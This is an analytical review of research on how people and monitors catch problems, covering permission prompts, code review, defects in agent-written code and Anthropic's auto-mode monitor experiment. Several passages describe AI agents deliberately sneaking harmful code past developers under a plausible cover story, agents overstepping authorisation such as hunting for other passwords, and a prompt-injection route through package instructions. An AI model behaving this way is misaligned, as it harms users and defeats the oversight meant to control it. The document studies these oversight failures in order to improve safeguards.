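Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. About half of them (53%) denied either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and almost any method can predict answers that consistent. The others seemed to weigh each request, and for them the classifier in the table was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the consistent participants may have been answering by reflex. If so, their answers were a poor record of what they wanted, and the classifier was scored as correct for predicting the reflex.

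The comparison probably made ask-on-first-use look better than it is, because the simulation counted only requests that exposed sensitive data. The real system also prompts users about harmless checks, such as whether the phone has a location service. In the 2015 study, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive, so people's first answers may often have been about something quite different from what the app did later.

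The human baseline in this comparison is also unusual, because it is a rule that reuses old answers rather than a person who considers each request. Such a person would have had an error rate of zero by definition, because their answers were the ground truth. In practice, nobody could have considered every request, since apps made a sensitive one about every six seconds.

### When the answers had consequences

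People might answer differently if denying a request could break an app. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, tested this by enforcing the answers of 37 people for a week. To keep apps from crashing, the phone usually gave them fake data after a denial, such as a loop of whale song in place of microphone audio.

These participants denied 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier study, although the people and the set of permissions also differed. The median error rate was 20% for ask-on-first-use, about 10% for a classifier running on the phone, and about 5% for one that ran on a computer afterwards. The researchers could evaluate the phone classifier for 31 of the participants.

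The improvement may have come mostly from allowing requests that people wanted. The researchers also calculated F-scores, which have a maximum of 1 and for denials combine the hit rate with the share of denials that were correct. For denials, the score was 0.45 with ask-on-first-use, 0.50 with the classifier on the phone and 0.51 with the one on the computer. For approvals, the scores were 0.73, 0.83 and 0.89, respectively. When most requests are welcome, a method can halve the overall error rate while getting only slightly better at picking out the unwelcome ones.

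The interviews at the end also showed that 31.4% of participants did not know that their answer to a first-use prompt would apply to all later requests. Most of them thought it would last for a limited time, such as a single session or request.

Mendes, Brandão and colleagues (2022) collected far more decisions in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, but did not test a classifier. They lent phones to 93 people in Portugal, most of them students, for at least a week. The phones showed a prompt for every request for sensitive data, unless the user had answered the same question in the past 30 minutes, and enforced the answers. Participants said 46% of the requests they answered were unexpected, but still allowed 38% of these.

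Participants answered 65,261 prompts and denied 21,998 of them. Android's usual policy would have allowed 9,950 of the denied requests, because the person had accepted an earlier request by the same app for the same permission. Mendes and colleagues report privacy violations 15% of the time, which is the share of all decisions. The miss rate is the share of denied requests, which is 45%.

Mendes and colleagues describe their 15% as identical to the 2017 study's result, but the 15.4% in that study also included wanted requests that the policy denied. The comparable figure is 10% of decisions, or a miss rate of about 17%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how each team modelled the policy. The 2017 simulation treated a first refusal or approval as permanent, while Mendes and colleagues assumed that an app could ask again after a refusal and that only an approval was permanent.

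## Code review and the checking of AI agents' finished work

In code review, a programmer reads and comments on a colleague's changes to a program, usually before the changes go into the shared version. In 1976 Fagan set out a highly structured form of review that included a meeting. Most organisations now use a lighter process in which reviewers look at each change in their own time, using a specialised tool (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, *Less is More*, 2022). Someone who checks a coding agent's finished work has much the same job.

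Reviewers have more time and information than people who answer permission prompts. They can spend minutes or hours reading the whole change, running the code and questioning its author. An approver usually has little more than the proposed command to go on, and the agent is waiting for an answer.

In another respect the reviewer's task is harder, because a permission prompt points to the action in question, while a reviewer may have to find one bad line among hundreds without knowing whether there is one. Review also comes too late to prevent some harms, such as the loss of files that an agent deleted while working. Miss rates from code review therefore don't apply directly to permission prompts, but they show how often programmers overlook problems when they have time and information that approvers usually lack.

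### Planted flaws in human-written code

Researchers can test code reviewers by giving them code with known vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. In one study from the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Their effectiveness was low overall and varied a lot from person to person, but neither experience nor education predicted it.

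Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. They may therefore have differed partly in how readily they called something a flaw, which in signal detection terms is a difference in criterion. Some developers may also have spent longer on the task and reported more of everything.

These developers knew they were looking for security flaws, but most code review doesn't focus on security. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested what people find when nobody mentions it. They recruited 146 participants online, most of them working in software, and told them only that the study was about improving code review. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations.

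Both versions of the code failed to check what users typed in. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types part of a database command into an ordinary input field and the program runs it. The other accepted negative numbers where only positive ones made sense, which users could exploit. After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

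| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the first review of the unchecked number, but its own counts give 21%.)

In the first review, 35% of reviewers missed the SQL injection flaw and 79% missed the other, although both flaws had the same underlying cause and much the same remedy. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. SQL injection appears in textbooks and a popular web comic, and many of those who caught it said it was common and easy to notice. An approver might similarly recognise a notorious command but miss an ordinary-looking one that is dangerous only in its context.

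The warning helps separate inattention from ignorance. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it once they knew there was something to find, so they must already have had the knowledge. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it after the warning. No comparison group looked again without a warning, so some of these finds may be due to the second look.

The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check that participants were making an effort, and 70 of the 146 (48%) missed it. Those who found the bug were no more or less likely to find the vulnerability, which counts against the idea that the bug distracted them.

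### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tested whether instructions would help reviewers find vulnerabilities. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users on a website and contained two vulnerabilities. If a certain database operation failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that security experts have long considered broken.

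One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the second group's instructions plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a widely used security guide, and the other had only the seven that were relevant to this code. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws.

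| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the broken algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers with security instructions were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of finds divided by the number of misses, and it is larger than the ratio of detection rates. Across both flaws, the detection rate was 54% with instructions and 12% without, a ratio of about four and a half. The "seven times more likely" in the 2021 paper is also a ratio of odds, and the detection rates in that study differed by a factor of three.

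Even so, a few sentences of instruction had a very large effect. Reviewers who got no instructions and missed the logged password most often said they were focusing on other things, such as the code's structure. Those who missed the broken algorithm most often cited a lack of knowledge. Three reviewers said that finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. People who approve an agent's actions could make the same assumption if they know that a monitor also checks those actions.

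The checklists produced no measurable improvement, although two of their questions were about the flaws in the code. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing their review, and others ignored it. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about 20 percentage points.

Both experiments put a vulnerability into every version of the code and scored only whether reviewers found it. They did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear whether the instructions made reviewers better at recognising flaws or just readier to object. Some of the improvement must be genuine, since reviewers got credit only for identifying the actual flaw, and someone who complained at random would rarely find it.

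Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found the flaws in either experiment. In 2021, reviewers did better if they reviewed code more frequently or said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code. The latter also predicted who found the logged password in 2022. With samples of about 150 people and many overlapping measures of experience, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. Still, the results give little reason to assume that senior developers will catch flaws that junior developers miss.

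Adding a second reviewer may help more than using a more senior one. If two reviewers missed the SQL injection independently, both would miss it 12% of the time, compared with 35% for one reviewer. Both would still miss the unchecked number 62% of the time. The real rates are probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same problems.

Reviewers might do better or worse at work than in these two experiments. At work they know the code and have more at stake, which should make them more attentive. But most people who opened the links to the experiments dropped out, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average. An earlier study that Braz and colleagues cite found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, were about possible security flaws. Another, of more than 3,000 open-source projects, concluded that code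 review does reduce security bugs. These findings are compatible because a reviewer who misses most flaws still removes some.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* studies code that an agent wrote on the participant's behalf, rather than code that people wrote. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, made a visible mistake in another, and made a silent mistake in the third. The visible mistake caused automatic checks to fail with a comment explaining the problem, while the silent mistake passed the checks.

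According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. After the first round, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The improvement is probably because many had just learned that they had handed over faulty code. One participant said this made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped. The first round is probably closer to everyday use, where people rarely learn promptly and reliably what they missed.

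Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unfixed over both rounds. This rate is slightly too high for a comparison with approvers, who only have to notice a problem, not repair it. Participants noticed four of the 43 defects but failed to fix them, and counting those as detections gives a miss rate of 55%.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check of the agent's work beyond the required one, such as running an example or asking the agent a question. They mostly went wrong in choosing what to check. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

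The researchers traced each attempt to see where it failed. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, participants had the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

Participants were about equally likely to do extra checks in both rounds (92% and 91%), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. A log that recorded only whether people had checked the agent's work would not have shown this improvement.

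Skill seemed to matter more here than in the code review experiments. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

#### Differences between tasks

The average also hides large differences between the six defects:

| Task | What the agent got wrong | Fixed |
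|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Kept the first status report instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request read instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

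A study using only the billing task would have reported a miss rate of 25%, and one using only the class schedule would have reported 92%. None of these defects is obviously unusual, and the researchers did not notice the difference in difficulty during their pilot. Six defects are too few to estimate how often people miss defects in general.

#### After a visible failure

After a visible failure, participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between. A visible failure seems to make people more careful, and a single success seems to be enough to make them relax again.

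That would be important for permission prompts, where long runs of harmless requests usually separate the dangerous ones. But the evidence is thin, because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between. One success in their 11 tasks is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 41%, if the tasks are treated as independent. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

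The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives an overall rate of 40% (14 of 35) for silent defects that came after a visible failure, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%.

Some of the gap could reflect task difficulty, since different tasks tended to fall in different positions. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average, but *Looks Fine to Me* still treats the result as suggestive, which seems right.

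Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). This comparison can't rule out an effect of visible failures, however. Each participant had the same order of tasks in both rounds, so half of the "before" cases were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The participants also worked under unusual conditions. They wore eye-tracking glasses, which may have encouraged them to pay attention, but nothing bad would happen if their code was wrong. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

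### Confidence as a guide to detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place.

To judge whether confidence was informative, this figure has to be compared with participants' confidence when they had fixed the defect, which was only slightly higher. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones, and in the second it was 4.22 and 3.94. Confidence alone therefore gave little indication of whether the code was sound. Learning the results of the first round didn't make participants' confidence noticeably more accurate in the second.

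Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Their average rating was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so the ratings are useful for comparing one person's tasks and much less useful for comparing people.

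Time spent on a task was an even better sign of whether participants had caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the missed defects. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

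Programmers also seem to be overconfident about related tasks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions that an AI model had written. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when the program runs, so that programmers can catch errors. The participants were poor at judging whether the assertions were correct and complete, and plain-language explanations did not help overall. The finding about explanations matters for permission prompts because explaining the proposed command is a natural way to try to improve them.

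### Sabotage during a five-hour task

The defects in these experiments were, or appeared to be, honest mistakes. *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether developers would notice an agent that was working against them. Over 100 participants each spent around five hours on a coding task with one of four AI models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax M2.7. The agent tried to get harmful code into the project.

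Of these developers, 94% failed to detect the sabotage. Given the sample of 100, the true rate is likely between about 87% and 98%, so it is safe to conclude that most developers miss the sabotage in this task. Judging by their feedback, participants missed it because they reviewed little of the code, the agent had a plausible cover story and they trusted the agent too much.

Because of the first reason, the result measures whether people look at the code more than how well they can recognise harmful code. That is a reason to take it seriously as a realistic baseline, since the study was designed to resemble real work and people who use agents for hours at a time probably read little of the code. It is weaker evidence of how an attentive reviewer who reads every line would perform. The result also comes from one task, and the differences between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that another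 task could have produced quite a different rate.

In one condition, a safety monitor warned the developers. The warnings made sabotage succeed less often, but 56% of participants still accepted the harmful code. The difference between this figure and the 94% who failed to detect sabotage is not the monitor's exact benefit, because accepting code after a warning is slightly different from failing to detect sabotage.

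Chrome and Firefox users clicked through only 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. Developers ignored the monitor much more often, possibly because they had spent hours working with the agent and it had an explanation for what it was doing. A browser warning usually concerns a page the user has only just tried to open. A monitor that can only advise may therefore detect a dangerous action without preventing it.

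### Making an agent's steps easier to check

If people miss errors because there is too much to read, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. It shows a long record of its plan, actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. The tasks were to find information online and were not dangerous, but checking the results is much like code review.

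The researchers first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. A reasonable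 approach can still go wrong at one step, and a summary tends to hide that step.

For the final experiment, the researchers built a new display based on the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the old display and half with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

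They judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the old display and 77.1% with the new one. With 48 judgments for each display, that is a difference of two answers. The published averages also make it possible to work out the two kinds of error separately:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
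| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when rejecting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People therefore missed 46% of the errors with both displays. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people raised two false alarms with the old one.

It did seem to help them catch errors about 40 seconds faster, although the confidence interval includes zero. The rise in confidence when people accepted wrong answers was larger, but its interval only just excludes zero. Neither result is firm, because the study had 12 participants.

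The new display may also have made participants' confidence ratings less useful. With the old display, participants were clearly less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so a system could have used their ratings to decide which answers needed a second look. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both.

One possible cause is the marks beside the requirements, which showed participants a green tick for each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. The researchers had added these marks by hand to imitate an automatic system.

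## The experiment with 1,053 testers of Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic made its action monitor, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. To support the change, Anthropic published statistics on how users answer permission prompts and the results of an experiment that tested 1,053 people and the monitor on the same dangerous commands.

### Approval statistics from ordinary use

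Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that relying on permission prompts seemed workable because most Claude Code users are developers, who can read commands and know what destructive ones do. Within weeks, however, the company saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The only figure Anthropic gives as evidence is an approval rate of roughly 93%, but careful users could also approve that share of prompts.

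Anthropic first reported the 93% approval rate in its March 2026 account of the monitor. By August the rate was 97%, so the share of prompts that users denied had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands. The mix of users was also changing quickly, since their number doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic doesn't say which explanation is right.

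Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic compares the two rates and suggests that people scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but the rates would probably differ even if people read plans and prompts with equal care, because a plan gives people more to object to. Someone might reject a plan because it leaves out a feature they wanted, and a plan is easy to change before the work has begun.

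Rejecting many plans doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly assigned the option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's recommendation was random, they can't have followed it simply because it was the better advice.

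Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow rules, which let Claude Code run certain kinds of command without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter, carries little risk. But 5% had a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because an agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything. These may be percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had let the agent do almost anything.

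A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Some of these users may work in a sandbox, where going without prompts is much safer. Outside a sandbox, a session without prompts has no approver, so every dangerous action the agent attempts goes ahead unless something else stops it. The 97% excludes sessions without prompts because it counts only the prompts that people saw.

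### What changes with experience

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code usage, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

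Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't intervene in about 91% of turns.

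Interruptions are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. According to a Claude model that classified 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger, though some of the corrections may have been. An interruption also comes too late to prevent harm such as file deletion if the agent has already done it.

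Some of the trend may also reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day or more. These people may have been more willing to automate approvals from the start. The study observed ordinary use, so it could not separate the effects of experience from such differences between users.

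### Design and results of the experiment

None of these statistics shows what share of dangerous actions people approve. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

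The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), a miss rate of 86.4%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), a miss rate of 11%. With so many testers, sampling error is small, and the true miss rate for similar people under the same conditions is probably between 84% and 88%.

Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the monitor allowed. Together with the totals, this is enough to work out the whole table:

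| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the monitor both stopped 137 of the dangerous commands. The monitor's advantage comes from the 800 that it blocked and the testers approved. The testers stopped six that the monitor missed, and the remaining 110 got past both. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the monitor's would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110.

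Both approvers judged the same commands, so the gap can't be due to one of them getting an easier set, but they may have had different information. In normal use the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of each session the monitor was given in this experiment. The testers were present for the whole session, though they may not have been paying attention.

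### Whether attention fell during the session

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Habituation would produce this pattern, since the prompts look alike and follow one another quickly. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they are more likely to reach 50. The tasks may also have differed, since some work requires many more commands.

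This could produce a decline even if nobody's attention changed. Suppose that careful testers always block 22% of dangerous commands and hasty testers always block 5%. If 70% of the people tested early were careful and everyone tested after 50 prompts was hasty, the block rate would fall from 17% to 5%. Removing every careful tester from the later group would take very strong sorting, so differences between people probably don't explain the whole decline, though they could easily explain part of it.

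A better design would randomize the position of the dangerous prompt before each session and make sure that nearly every tester reached it. Anthropic says only that the prompt appeared partway through.

It also doesn't report how many people were in each group, but the overall rate of 13.6% limits how many could have seen the dangerous prompt late in a session. If no more than 17% of testers blocked the dangerous prompt at any stage, at most about 300 saw it after 50 other prompts. With 300 people, the true rate late in a session would probably be between 3% and 8%. With only 40, the 5% would be two people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

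Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, compared with 86.4% overall. Even if habituation caused the whole decline in detection, keeping testers as attentive as they were early on would have prevented only about 4% of the misses. The testers may have arrived with habits from earlier work, or they may never have intended to read the prompts. Limiting the number of prompts in a session would not be enough to fix either problem.

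### What the missing false-alarm rates could change

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the monitor blocked harmless commands in the experiment. It could apparently have done so by counting the answers to the many ordinary prompts in the sessions.

Without these rates, we cannot tell whether the testers could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones at all. If they denied 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often Claude Code's users deny prompts in general, they would have denied dangerous commands between four and five times as often as harmless ones, for a d′ of about 0.8. After 50 prompts, the rates would be 5% for dangerous commands and 3% for harmless ones, for a d′ of about 0.2. If the testers instead denied 13.6% of harmless prompts, the same rate as for dangerous ones, their d′ over the whole experiment would be zero.

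The monitor probably didn't reach 89% by being far too strict, because an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of the actions in a sample of Anthropic employees' ordinary work. But that sample came from different users and tasks, so it doesn't show how often the monitor blocked harmless actions in this experiment.

### How the choice of commands affects the result

The number of distinct dangerous commands is also missing, and it matters more for the monitor's result than for the testers'. If there were only a few, each appeared in many sessions, and the monitor probably gave much the same answer each time. For example, if the study used nine commands equally often, and the monitor always blocked eight and always allowed the ninth, it would have blocked 936 commands, almost exactly the published number. The 89% would then be based on nine decisions rather than 1,053, and different commands could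 have changed it considerably.

This example is hypothetical, but other tests confirm that the choice of commands can make a large difference. On one set of dangerous tasks in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Claude Code's monitor blocked the command that caused the harm only 3.9% of the time.

The way the dangerous commands entered the session may also have helped the monitor. Anthropic says most of the monitor's failures come from mistaking something the user said for consent. In the experiment, the dangerous command replaced a harmless one the agent had proposed, so the tester had presumably said nothing that resembled a request for it. The March version of the monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, compared with 11% in the experiment.

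The testers should have benefited from the same thing. Anthropic says real overreach looks like reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent that can't log in may start searching the computer for other passwords. A command that is clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task ought to be easier to notice.

The prompt may not show the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even an attentive reader can't tell whether the command is safe without opening the file. The experiment's miss rate doesn't cover this kind of command.

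### How people might behave in their own work

People might do better than the testers when their own property is at risk. The testers had no files or passwords to lose and could correctly assume that a company's test environment was safe, so the consequences of approving a dangerous action were negligible for them. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed said that how closely they check an agent's actions depends on the consequences, the importance of the task, time pressure and their trust in the agent.

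Pay may have had a similar effect. Anthropic doesn't say how it paid the testers, but if they received a fixed amount for finishing, investigating a command would have taken time without earning them more. Some testers may also have assumed that an odd command was part of the study and that they were supposed to let it run.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. The announcement describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in its chart caption. Someone who doesn't know what a command does can miss the danger even when reading carefully. Unlike the first code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, Anthropic's didn't have participants look again after a warning, so it can't show whether the testers would have recognised the danger if they had read the commands.

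There are also reasons to expect ordinary users to do worse. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Every session contained a dangerous command, whereas someone at work may see none for weeks and stop expecting one. The testers also had only one session in which to form habits, while a regular user of Claude Code may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts every day.

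These effects shift the miss rate in opposite directions, and their sizes can't be measured from this experiment. The 86.4% miss rate is good evidence that paid testers in a test environment approve most commands that are obviously dangerous, but the rate for developers working on their own code could be much higher or lower.

### Evidence from real use

Anthropic's audit of real sessions, where users had something to lose, suggests that the problem isn't limited to test environments. The audit covered sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users chose which mode to work in, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

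*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. The reports can't provide a miss rate, because people rarely report the times when they denied a command and nothing happened.

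The reports also suggest that automatic approval causes more damage than careless answers to individual prompts, but the experiment measured only the answers. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts, and dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, approvers who catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see would catch only about 10% of them overall.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they review code and approve actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This supports the idea that conscientious programmers can be casual about approval prompts. They may assume they will catch any problem when they read the code, but a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

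A developer who approves requests to read files without close review but inspects every deletion would count towards the 61%, so the figure is not a miss rate, and some of this behaviour may be sensible. The developers also reported their own habits and were not a representative sample. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review, so awareness of the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. The survey can't show why, but people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and have more prompts to answer.

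### Anthropic's interest and outside responses

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement of the new default, alongside the claim that teams using the monitor complete about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's companion piece about customers, says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

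The company chose the dangerous commands and decided which results to publish. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection against bias, but the announcement doesn't include the commands or the data from individual sessions. Another team would need at least the commands to repeat the experiment properly, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

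Even so, moderate bias could not reverse such a large difference in miss rates. The monitor would have had to miss almost eight times as many of these commands to do as badly as the testers. Anthropic's interest gives more reason to doubt that the monitor would block 89% of dangerous commands elsewhere than to doubt that the testers approved most of the ones they saw. The announcement also doesn't present the monitor as a full replacement for people, since it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems (those that a live service depends on).

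Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, and that the monitor is a better solution. He also pointed out that the monitor would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Willison was more sceptical about the monitor's protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. Anthropic had reported that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the monitor on, but he wanted more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison could not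 see how any version of the monitor would prevent this, and a person asked to approve the command would have little more information. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

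## Three further experiments on approving agent actions

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the company published no false-alarm rate for them. Three other experiments from 2026 also recorded how people responded to harmless requests. Participants ranged from players of an online game for programmers to people with no background in software, and one experiment varied how much information the prompt showed.

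### A one-minute game

*Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a scalex.dev blog post, comes with a game that gives players 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Some commands are routine, such as `git status`, which lists changed files. Others are threats, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to the user's Amazon cloud account. Players lose points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake.

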